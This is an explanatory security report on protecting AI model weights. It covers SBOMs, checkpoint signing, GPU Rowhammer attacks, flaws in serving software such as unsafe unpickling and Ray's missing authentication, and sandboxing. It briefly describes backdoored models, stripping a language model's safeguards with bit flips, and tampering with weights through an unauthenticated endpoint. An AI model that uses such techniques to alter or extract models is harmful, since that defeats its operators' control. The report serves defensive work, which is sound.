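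Each release needs a second build, and developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. This is hardest for large compiled packages like PyTorch, which a frontier developer has most reason to check. A company with a private fork controls both the source and the build, so it can at least build each version on two servers with different administrators and compare the files before the training cluster installs them.

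## Listing a model's components and detecting tampering

A company that keeps a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each system can search them when somebody publishes a flaw or discovers a malicious package. Without SBOMs, it has to inspect its machines. An SBOM speeds up the response but does not by itself prevent an attack. An accurate SBOM for a machine that installed the malicious LiteLLM release would have listed version 1.107.0, and the malware would still have run.

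An SBOM also can't show whether somebody has changed a model's files since the company saved them. For that, the company needs a hash of each file and a signature that protects the hashes.

### What an SBOM records

CISA published the current US guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, with 17 partner organisations in July 2026. It lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components.

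Ten of the 17 fields are new since the 2021 edition, including the hash. The new edition also extends the list from top-level dependencies to every transitive dependency. Many projects received LiteLLM through another package, so a top-level list would have omitted it. CISA wants readers to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not on the list. This works only if the list is complete, so authors have to state which information they don't know and which they are withholding.

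### What the AI versions add

In 2023 CISA wrote that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). But CISA's new guidance adds no fields for AI and instead refers readers to a list that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May.

The G7 list has seven groups of fields, covering the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Four kinds of information are particularly useful for protecting weights:

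- **Hashes** of the weight files and datasets.
- **Lineage**, meaning the models from which developers fine-tuned or distilled this one. If a company learns that an outside model has a backdoor, lineage shows which of its own models learned from it.
- **Training details**, such as the method and the settings.
- **Infrastructure**, including frameworks, firmware and a link to a list of the hardware.

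The G7 guidance also asks SBOM authors to record when one component derives from another, so that an SBOM can show forks and fixes copied into older versions. This matters for companies that run private forks, because a fork's version number can be misleading.

The two dominant file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both hold most of this information. The CycloneDX version for AI is called an ML-BOM (machine learning bill of materials). SPDX 3.0 added an AI profile, a set of extra fields for models.

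| Information | CycloneDX ML-BOM | SPDX 3.0 AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An AI package |
| Training data | A component of type "data" | A dataset package with a "trained on" link |
| Base model | An ancestor in the model's pedigree | A "descendant of" link |
| Training configuration | The attached model card, or custom properties | Fields for hyperparameters and training information |
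| File hashes | A list of hashes for each component | A hash attached to each package or file |

CycloneDX keeps most facts about a model in its model card, which makes a single record easy to read. SPDX relies more on links between separate items, which suits a company that uses one dataset for many models. The difference is small enough that a company should probably choose the format its existing scanners read. Which fields to use within a format is less settled. *Minimum Elements*, a draft mapping for the SBOM checker sbomqs, puts details of a model's creation in either the model card or custom properties. If two companies chose differently, a search that found these details in one company's records would miss them in the other's. Buyers who want SPDX's AI fields should ask for version 3.0 by name, because the ISO standard that CISA cites for SPDX dates from 2021, before those fields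 existed.

### Which rules are binding

Neither the CISA guidance nor the G7 list is mandatory. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 list to change as AI develops.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is binding, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. As adopted, the law applies in full from 11 December 2027 and requires the SBOM to cover at least the top-level dependencies. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a list much less complete than CISA's, and does not have to publish it. Because the law covers products on the EU market, a developer's internal training cluster presumably falls outside it. For the systems that hold frontier weights, an SBOM is therefore mostly voluntary, and outsiders will see one only if the developer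 agrees.

A developer has some reason to keep an SBOM private, since an attacker can also use a full list of versions to work out which published flaws to try. CISA accepts access controls as long as people who need the SBOM can get it.

### A record for one checkpoint

Suppose a company saves an SBOM with every checkpoint. A shortened CycloneDX record for an invented training run might look like this:

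```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": {"component": {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "run-417", "version": "step-90000",
    "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
      {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "base-model-2"}]},
    "properties": [{"name": "loaded-format", "value": "pickle"}]}},
  "components": [
    {"type": "library", "name": "torch", "version": "2.9.1",
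     "purl": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.9.1"},
    {"type": "data", "name": "code-mix-3"},
    {"type": "file", "name": "step-90000.safetensors",
     "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 characters)"}]}
  ]
}
```

A "purl" is a standard identifier that names both a package and its package index. This avoids the confusion between "torch" and "pytorch" in some vulnerability databases.

In January 2026 PyTorch disclosed the flaw in its restricted checkpoint loader that version 2.10.0 fixed. With all the records in one place, a few lines of Python find every run that used an older version:

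```
from packaging.version import Version

for record in records:
    model = record["metadata"]["component"]
    for part in record["components"]:
        if (part.get("purl", "").startswith("pkg:pypi/torch@")
                and Version(part["version"]) < Version("2.10.0")):
            print(model["name"], model["version"], part["version"])
```

For the record above, this prints "run-417 step-90000 2.9.1". The query has to compare versions as numbers. As text, 2.9.1 sorts after 2.10.0 because the character 9 comes after the character 1, so the query would miss this run.

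The result still includes too many runs, because the flaw affects a program only when it loads a pickle checkpoint. The version of PyTorch that saved a checkpoint doesn't matter here. This is why the example has a custom property for the format of the file that the run loaded at the start. It lets the company sort the results, as in these four invented runs:

| Run | torch | What it loaded | Exposed to the flaw? |
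|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 2.9.1 | Pickle file from a public hub | Yes, investigate first |
| 418 | 2.9.1 | The company's own pickle checkpoint | Only if an intruder could alter it |
| 419 | 2.9.1 | safetensors only | No |
| 420 | 2.10.0 | Pickle file from a public hub | No |

The query can still give wrong results for three kinds of system. A private fork may be labeled 2.9.1 even though it already includes the fix. A nightly build numbered 2.11 passes the query even if its code predates the fix, so the record should include the exact source revision. A program that tests or converts models may load checkpoints without saving any, so it has no record unless the company also makes SBOMs for running programs.

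CISA's guidance states that SBOMs significantly improve response time but gives no figures. The claim is plausible for a query like this one, which takes seconds, but patching and investigating the affected machines take much longer, and the SBOM helps less with that. The G7 group concludes that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and needs to be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

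### How complete real records are

The largest study of AI SBOMs found that most contain little beyond the model's identity. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool from OWASP, a software security foundation, to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects what each model's page declares and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no record scored above 68.7.

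| Information | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

The average score overstates the quality of the records. A fifth of the points are for stating the file format, its version and two similar facts about the SBOM itself, which the tool fills in automatically. Nearly every record also has a description, but only 211 descriptions contain more than placeholder text.

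But some of the gaps may come from the tool. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, are empty in all 97,940 records. Some publishers presumably do describe what their models are for, so the tool probably never fills in those fields. Several of the seven have names from SPDX's AI profile, although the tool writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may have affected the results.

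The study checks whether information is present, not whether it is true, so a record that names the wrong dataset still gets the points. The 269 records with the top score include many compressed copies of well-known models that other people republished, so a full record isn't evidence that the publisher is trustworthy. CISA is more optimistic about ordinary SBOMs and writes that recipients can now expect accurate data. But in the same document, it treats checking accuracy as out of scope and suggests analysing the software itself to find components that the SBOM omits.

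These results concern public models. A frontier developer can do much better for its own models, because its training program can write the record while it runs, so nobody has to reconstruct the facts from a web page. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this and also signs the record.

### Hashing and signing a checkpoint

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character value. Changing one bit of the file changes the value completely, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same value. But a hash stored beside the checkpoint gives little protection, because an intruder who can change the file can usually replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem, because only the holder of a private key can make one and anybody with the matching public key can check it.

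The procedure has four steps:

1. **Hash every file in the checkpoint.** This includes the configuration, the chat template and any Python code as well as the weights.
2. **List the file names with their hashes.**
3. **Sign the list**, preferably on a separate machine, so that an intruder on the training cluster can't sign altered files.
4. **Verify at every load.** The loading program checks the signature, the signer's identity and the name of the checkpoint. It then hashes the files again and refuses to continue if a value differs or if it finds a file that isn't on the list.

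Signing the whole list once is safer than signing each file separately. A large model occupies many files, and with only separate signatures, an attacker could replace one file with the same part of an older checkpoint and every signature would still be valid. Checking the checkpoint's name prevents an attacker from substituting an entire old checkpoint.

OpenSSF Model Signing, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, carries out most of this procedure. By default it uses Sigstore, a public signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. The signer therefore doesn't have to guard a private key for years, but anyone who takes over the account can sign. Sigstore also adds each signature to a public log, where the account's owner can notice signatures they did not make. A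 closed developer may not want a public log to show when it finishes each checkpoint. It can instead use the tool with its own keys, which it then has to protect.

Verification takes time, which gives engineers a reason to skip it. Suppose one processor core can hash 1.5 gigabytes per second. For the 1,560 gigabytes of Kimi K3:

1,560 ÷ 1.5 = 1,040 seconds, or about 17 minutes

With 16 cores, the check takes about 65 seconds if the storage can keep up, which is a modest delay for a server that then runs for days. The loading program should verify the same copy that it loads, because somebody could change a file on shared storage between the check and a later read.

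### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only that the files have not changed since someone with access to the key signed them. LiteLLM's own release process signed the malicious version in October, and a company could likewise sign a model that an attacker had trained to have a backdoor.

A company can narrow this gap by signing each checkpoint as soon as the training program saves it. If an intruder later inserts code into a stored checkpoint, as the ByteDance intern did, the next verification will fail. If the company signs only the finished model, it may sign the intruder's changes too. An insider with permission to sign can still approve altered files, so the people who can write to checkpoint storage should not also control the signing key.

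Some researchers want signed records to cover a model's training. AIBoMGen's records include hashes of the datasets and details of the training environment. Erfan and colleagues also describe AICert, which uses security hardware to tie a model to its training configuration and data. Such a record could prove which data the developer used, but somebody would still have to check the data for poisoning.

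Compressing a model for serving also changes the hash of every weight file, so the original signature no longer applies. The conversion program should verify the original before converting it and record the hashes of both versions, and the developer should then sign the new files. Otherwise, the copies on public-facing servers, which outsiders can reach most easily, cannot be traced to the signed checkpoint.

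Verification checks only the model's files on disk. Someone who changes the weights in GPU memory while the model is running leaves those files and their signature intact, so verification doesn't detect the change.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and change bits there, even if the program has no permission to write to them. This problem, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

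In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced Rowhammer bit flips for the first time on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They left the card's optional error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to repair small errors, turned off. They found only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but single flips were enough to ruin five image-recognition models.

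| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The test images fall into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. One bit does so much damage because of the way computers store fractions. A 16-bit weight has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (a power of two) and ten for the remaining digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent and so multiplies the weight by 2 to the power of 16:

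0.5 × 65,536 = 32,768

That huge value spreads through the rest of the calculation. Flipping the last of the ten digit bits would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005, and the flips among those bits had almost no effect on accuracy.

The table shows the worst result of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were usually enough. The attack required the attacker's program to share the GPU with the victim's, and the victim to use memory-management software that immediately reuses freed memory. The models are also tiny compared with frontier models. A model that suddenly guesses at random is easy to notice, so subtler changes would be more worrying. The later GPUThor paper cites research that removed a language model's safeguards with at most 25 targeted flips. An attacker would need to control the position of each flip, which is much harder than hitting a top exponent bit somewhere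 in the model.

### NVIDIA's mitigation and the attacks that followed

NVIDIA responded in 2025 by recommending that users turn on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC on these cards corrects one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detects two. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. It stopped GPUHammer and three attacks that researchers published in 2026, because the few bits that each attack flipped were almost never close together.

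Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to cause far more. These are the published results for the A6000 with ECC off:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With so many flips, some fall within the same 16 bytes. Across four card models, the team found 387 double flips, which ECC would detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it could "correct" to a wrong value without warning. These counts suggest that an attacker would cause nearly two hundred detectable errors for each silent one. A silent error could still leave a wrong weight that nobody will find, which is the danger that The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) emphasises. On the A6000 with ECC on, the team caused about one detectable error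 an hour, and each made the GPU unusable until somebody reset it.

Attackers can do more harm by targeting the tables that control which memory a program may use. On the A6000, an ordinary program took over the host computer even with ECC on. An attacker with that control can read any weights on the machine, so memory corruption can be used to steal them. The Next Web reports this result for all four cards, but Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on only for the A6000 because their cloud provider did not allow it on the others.

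None of this has been shown on the chips that train most frontier models. Those chips use a different kind of memory, HBM, and neither team produced any bit flips on the HBM cards it tested. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since ECC-protected cards also looked safe for a year after GPUHammer. For now, the people most at risk are researchers who keep weights on workstations with GDDR6 cards and cloud customers who share such cards with strangers.

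NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for US researchers, the company now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. It also recommends data centre products where security matters most, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. The IOMMU blocks the takeover that relies on double flips. Lin and colleagues still succeeded with the IOMMU on by using a triple flip, but they found only one that was suitable on the A6000.

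GPUThor has no CVE, so a vulnerability scanner that looks up CVEs will not report it. But a company whose hardware inventory records the GPU model in each machine can find its A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 cards with one query. It should move valuable weights off any of these cards that also run untrusted code, and avoid sharing a GPU between users who don't trust one another.

An operator can also check weights in memory while a model is serving users. Loading often rearranges or converts the numbers, so their hash will not match the signed file's hash. The operator can take a new hash in GPU memory right after a verified load, repeat it at intervals and reload the model if the value changes. Running a few fixed prompts with known answers takes less compute and would catch the kind of collapse in the table, though probably not a subtle change. During training the weights change at every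 step, so the developer has no fixed value to compare them with and must rely on ECC, error monitoring and control over who can run programs on the cluster.

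## Securing the software that serves models

Serving programs hold the decrypted weights while they process input from untrusted users, so a flaw that lets an outsider run code there can give that person direct access to the weights. Most of the serious flaws researchers have disclosed since 2023 were in channels that programs in the serving stack use to communicate with each other and that users were never meant to reach.

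### The path of a request

vLLM handles a request roughly like this:

1. A web server receives the request, checks the user's API key (a password for programs) and splits the text into tokens.
2. A scheduler groups the request with others that are waiting.
3. The scheduler passes the group to worker processes, usually one for each GPU and sometimes on several machines.
4. The workers check a cache of intermediate results, so that they don't process the same opening text twice. The cache can sit in GPU memory or in a separate program, such as LMCache, that many workers share.
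5. The GPUs use the weights to compute the answer one token at a time, and the web server returns it.

These programs exchange messages over network connections, even when they all run on one machine. In the forum thread *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a user listed one vLLM engine's open connections. Several accepted messages only from the same machine, but one accepted them from any network. PyTorch's distributed features probably opened that one. According to *Security*, vLLM's guide for operators, vLLM uses these features even on a single machine, and by default they listen on every network the machine is connected to.

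Only the workers hold the weights, but an intruder who gets into the web server or the cache can often reach the workers, because the channels between machines don't authenticate senders. If an operator uses Ray to manage several machines, vLLM by default copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers. These can include cloud storage keys, which an intruder might use to download the stored checkpoint.

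### Sixteen disclosed flaws

The table groups 16 flaws by who could reach them. To exploit any of the first nine, an attacker needed access to an internal port, a numbered connection point meant only for the stack's own programs or its administrators.

| Product | Date | Who could reach the flaw | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray (CVE-2023-48022, disputed) | November 2023 | Anyone who can reach the cluster's dashboard | Running code | Optional access tokens from 2.52.0 |
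| Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | October 2024 | Anyone who can reach an internal port | Running code | 0.0.41 |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | May 2025 | Anyone who can reach an internal port | Running code | Newer engine by default |
| TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | May 2025 | Anyone who can reach an internal port | Running code | 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | June 2025 | Anyone who can reach an internal port | Running code | Pickle replaced |
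| LightLLM (CVE-2026-90919) | September 2026 | Anyone who can reach the configuration server | Running code | None listed at disclosure (affects versions up to 1.2.0) |
| LMCache (CVE-2026-105192) | October 2026 | Anyone who can reach the shared cache server | Running code | 0.5.6 |
| SGLang (CVE-2026-111391) | October 2026 | Anyone who can reach the debugging port, if it is on | Running code | None listed at disclosure (affects 0.5.10 to 0.5.22) |
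| llama.cpp (CVE-2026-137567) | November 2026 | Anyone who can reach its server for sharing work between machines | Crash or running code | Build b12658 |
| Triton (three CVEs) | August 2025 | Anyone who can send it requests | Running code | 25.07 |
| Ray (CVE-2025-62593) | November 2025 | A website that a developer running Ray visits | Running code | 2.52.0 |
| vLLM (CVE-2026-55646) | 2026 | Users who can upload audio | Memory exhaustion | 0.24.0 |
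| vLLM (CVE-2026-71486) | August 2026 | Users with an account | Overload | 0.26.0 |
| vLLM (CVE-2026-105756) | September 2026 | Users of a server connected to LMCache | Crash | 0.30.0 |

### Internal channels that unpickled any message

In 2024 Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring software as it runs, examined Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its Llama models. Llama Stack used a function from the Python version of ZeroMQ, a general-purpose messaging library, that both receives and unpickles a message. Unpickling can run code, so anyone who could connect to the server's port could run commands on the server.

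Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. It named the pattern ShadowMQ.

Some repairs were more thorough than others. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to MessagePack, formats that carry only data. NVIDIA made the receiver check that the sender knows a secret key, which blocks senders who lack the key but gives no protection against an intruder who has stolen it. vLLM made a newer engine the default. The older engine remained vulnerable, according to CybersecAsia, so operators who had chosen it were still exposed after updating.

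SGLang's maintainers acknowledged the problem but fixed only part of it. Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project, was still vulnerable when Oligo published its findings in November 2025. Oligo calls such flaws "shadow vulnerabilities" because they persist without a CVE. A company that searches its software inventory for known CVEs will miss these flaws.

Copying clearly spread the flaw among vLLM, SGLang and Modular. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, and The Hacker News (2025) describes it as the root cause of all the related flaws, but Oligo's report does not show that vLLM or NVIDIA copied Meta's code. Their developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently, since its documentation gave little warning. A company reviewing its own code should search for any use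 of that function as well as for files copied from the affected projects. Oligo adds that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones.

A project that copies code also has to merge in later repairs itself, as the owner of a private fork does.

The same mistake kept appearing after the first disclosures. LMCache released the first version affected by its flaw in October 2025, five months after vLLM's flaw became public. When LMCache runs as a separate server, workers connect to it through ZeroMQ, and it unpickled part of their messages without checking who sent them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog disclosed this on 7 October 2026, before a fix existed. LMCache's official container images ran the program as root, the account with full permissions. Root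 access inside a container makes it much easier for an intruder to take control of the host machine, but does not guarantee it.

A fixed version followed nine days later. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a restricted form of MessagePack and no longer runs as root. It also changes the message format, so operators will probably have to update the cache server and every worker together.

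LightLLM had the same flaw in code that did not use ZeroMQ. Its configuration server unpickled the first message from anyone who connected, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026). Banning ZeroMQ would therefore not remove this kind of flaw. A reviewer needs to find every place where a program unpickles data received over a network.

### Text run as code, and memory errors

SGLang has a debugging tool that records a model's internal values. An engineer can send it a short filter expression to choose which values to record, and SGLang evaluates that expression as Python code. The developers tried to limit what an expression could do, but OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a way around the limits that lets an outsider run any code in the scheduler process the next time the model computes something. Such limits are hard to get right because Python gives expressions so many ways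 to reach the rest of a program, and a fixed list of permitted filters would have been safer. The tool opens a port only if the operator sets one, so most SGLang servers were presumably never exposed.

llama.cpp, which runs GGUF models, includes a server that lets one computer use another's processor for part of a model's work. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach this server write outside the memory set aside for a tensor, because the program mishandled tensors with no elements. The result could be a crash or code execution. Many TensorFlow operators had the same kind of flaw, but this one was much easier to reach, because llama.cpp's server took instructions about tensors directly from the network.

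In August 2025 NVIDIA fixed three flaws in Triton, its general-purpose serving program. An outsider without an account could combine them to take control of the server. The attack went through the interface that handles ordinary requests, so a company that had closed every internal port would still have been vulnerable until it updated.

### Requests that overload the server

The three vLLM flaws at the bottom of the table let a user stop the service but not run code or read the weights. They are still worth fixing, because a single request could trigger some of them.

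In two cases vLLM had a limit but applied it too late. It allows audio files of up to 25 megabytes by default, but versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 read the whole upload into memory before checking its size, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-55646*. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) describes a feature that turned tokens back into text before checking how many there were. Tenable's *CVE-2026-5497* describes a third flaw, in which vLLM did not limit the number of video frames in a request. An attacker could send thousands of frames in one request through the ordinary chat interface, without logging in, and vLLM would decode them until it ran out of memory.

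According to vLLM's guide, a compressed tensor of a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes, because the sender declares the tensor's shape. vLLM now checks how large a tensor would become before expanding it, and by default refuses anything above 2 gigabytes.

The cache can expose customers' prompts, though not the model's weights. A server answers faster when it has cached the start of a prompt, so one customer can time the responses to learn whether another recently sent a particular text (CVE-2025-46570). The guide cites research in which this attack worked almost perfectly for openings of only eight tokens. Operators can prevent it by adding a secret value, called a cache salt, to each customer's requests, so that customers no longer share cached results. A malformed cache salt caused the crash fixed in version 0.30.0.

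### Ray's dispute over authentication

Ray spreads Python programs over many machines, and developers use it to train and serve models. For most of Ray's history, anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard could run jobs on the cluster.

In August 2023, the security company Bishop Fox reported this to Anyscale, which develops Ray. Protect AI had already reported two of the same flaws, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before the flaw became public.

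Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) reported that the company had fixed four of the five published flaws. Anyscale refused to call the fifth, the missing authentication, a vulnerability "or even a bug". Ray exists to run code that people send to it, so anyone with access to the dashboard can already do whatever an exploit would allow by submitting a job. Anyscale thought protection had to come from outside the cluster, and worried that users would rely too heavily on a login and neglect their networks. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release.

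Bishop Fox (2023) also advised users to run Ray on an isolated network. The two sides agreed on that precaution but disagreed about who was responsible when an operator did not take it. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the flaw as disputed.

In March 2024 Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers used Ray's missing authentication to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, in which a group took over clusters on several continents, possibly from September 2024 onwards. The group used Ray's ordinary scheduling features to spread to every machine in a cluster, and used the captured clusters to look for more victims. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

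The attackers mainly wanted computing power, but they also gained access to models and data. Lumelsky and Elbaz found companies' own models on some of the captured machines, including weights saved as PyTorch pickle files. One server had access to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. The researchers report that the attackers took database passwords and could have stolen the models, but do not say that any models were stolen. The attackers kept their processor use to about 60% to avoid attention. An attacker who only wanted to copy the weights would have used far less and been harder to notice.

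Ray gained authentication in version 2.52.0, nearly two years after Anyscale promised it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, calls it a missing layer in Ray's security. Every machine and user in a cluster shares one secret token, and Ray rejects requests without it. The announcement said that users would have to opt out, but Ray's design document, *Token Authentication*, lists the default as "disabled". Version 2.59 turned tokens on for new clusters that a program starts on its own machine, and version 2.61 is due to require them everywhere unless the operator opts out. Until then, if an operator starts a cluster by hand without creating a token, Ray gives a warning but leaves the cluster open.

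The token never expires. Ray stores it unencrypted, and it crosses the network in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. Anyone who steals it can run code on the whole cluster.

Version 2.52.0 also fixed a flaw that undermined the argument for relying on the network for security. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that a malicious website or advertisement could use a developer's Firefox or Safari browser to send commands to Ray running on the developer's machine. The machine did not have to accept connections from the internet, because the browser was already inside the network. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) adds that an attacker could use the flaw against other Ray servers nearby. By 18 August 2026, when a patch had been available for almost nine months, CISA had added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.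 Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, reports that US federal agencies had until 20 August to fix it.

### Were these ports ever on the internet?

vLLM's developers take the same position as Anyscale. Their guide states that the channels between machines running vLLM are "insecure by default" and that operators must put the machines on an isolated network. PyTorch's developers take the same view of their distributed features. If operators followed this advice, outsiders could not reach any of the first nine flaws in the table.

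Many Ray users have not followed it, although counts of exposed servers vary widely. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found 315 affected hosts in March 2024, while Oligo reported thousands of exposed servers that month. By November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number at more than 230,000, based on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They acknowledge that some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. They also describe the growth inconsistently, comparing the new figure with "a few thousand" in the text but calling it a tenfold increase in a caption, which would imply an earlier figure of more than 20,000.

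The number of unprotected Ray clusters could therefore be far below 230,000. The captured cluster with over a thousand machines is better evidence, because it shows that even an organisation with a large budget can leave Ray open. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections exposed to the internet, but could tie only some of them to servers that run models. Developers use ZeroMQ for many purposes besides AI.

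The projects' own defaults and examples are partly to blame. LMCache accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but until version 0.5.6 its Kubernetes example made the server listen on every network. Engineers who copied the official example got that exposed configuration, so it is hard to argue that nobody was supposed to put the port on a network.

These scans provide little evidence about frontier developers, who probably take more care to keep clusters off the internet. For them, internal ports matter once an intruder has entered the network, for example by stealing an engineer's password or compromising a package. A port that trusts every sender then lets the intruder move from one machine to all the others. Anyscale's reasoning no longer holds at that point, because it depends on everyone inside the network being trustworthy.

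### What vLLM's API key leaves open

According to vLLM's guide, an API key protects only some of the server's endpoints, mainly those that users normally need. Anyone who can connect to the server can use several others without a key, including some that run the model, some that pause it or cancel other people's requests, and one that updates the model's weights.

An attacker can use the last of these to tamper with the model without exploiting a software flaw. vLLM includes it for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model's weights change repeatedly while it generates answers. A server that only answers users does not need it. Checking the checkpoint's signature would not reveal this tampering.

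### Settings that block most of these attacks

An operator can block most of the listed attacks without waiting for a new version. The settings below are in rough order of how many cases they cover.

1. **Close the internal ports.** Put the workers, the cache and Ray on their own network, and have the firewall refuse all outside connections except those to the web server's port. This would have kept outsiders away from the first nine flaws in the table. Give each program a specific address to listen on, and check the address in any example configuration before using it. Anyscale publishes a tool that tests whether a Ray cluster is open.
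2. **Put a proxy in front of the web server.** The proxy should pass on only the addresses that users need and block the rest, including the one that updates weights. It can also check logins and limit how many requests each user sends.
3. **Turn off what the service doesn't use.** SGLang's debugging port and llama.cpp's server for sharing work both belong here. vLLM's development mode can run arbitrary commands on the engine, and the guide tells operators never to turn it on in production. vLLM's optional second interface, gRPC, has no login or encryption.
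4. **Require authentication between machines as well.** Turn on Ray's tokens without waiting for version 2.61, on developers' laptops as well as on clusters, and encrypt the traffic that carries them. vLLM can't encrypt its own internal traffic, so the operator has to add encryption at the network level. This slows down an intruder who has got past the firewall.
5. **Restrict what a request can make the server do.** Keep vLLM's size limits on, since setting one to zero removes it. A user can ask for up to 16,384 answers to one prompt by default, and the guide suggests 64 or 128 for public servers. If users can submit links to images or video, list the permitted websites and refuse redirects. Otherwise a user could have the server fetch a page from the company's internal network, which would get around the firewall.
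6. **Limit the damage.** Run each program under an account with few permissions. Keep storage keys out of the environment variables that vLLM copies to its workers. Let only vLLM's own account write to its cache folders, because vLLM loads files from them without checking for changes, and some of those files can run code.

None of the six measures would have stopped the attack on the Triton flaws, because it used the interface that has to stay open. A firewall doesn't stop the browser attack on Ray either. The operator has to install the fixed versions to prevent these attacks. Protection against the vLLM flaws that overload the server also depends partly on updates, since a limit doesn't help if the program checks it too late.

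## Isolating code and models that are not trusted

A sandbox limits what an intruder can reach after exploiting a flaw in the serving stack to run code. Frontier developers also run untrusted code deliberately, because their models write and execute programs during training and their researchers load outside models that no scanner can guarantee are safe. Sandboxed code always shares something with the rest of the system, even if only a network cable, and an attacker will try to escape through whatever is shared.

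### What the code shares with its host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and programs request access to them through system calls. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code inside can reach.

| Kind of sandbox | What the code shares with the host | Cost | GPU support | Suitable workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
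| Restricted process | The kernel, plus any files and devices the rules allow | Almost none | Full | The company's own programs, as a precaution |
| Container | The kernel | Very low | Full, through NVIDIA's toolkit | Code that somebody has reviewed |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel, plus the GPU driver if the code uses a GPU | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work | Some chips and driver versions | Model-written code that needs no GPU |
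| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | Memory and start-up time for a second kernel | Depends on the product, usually a whole GPU each | Outside models, and code from strangers |
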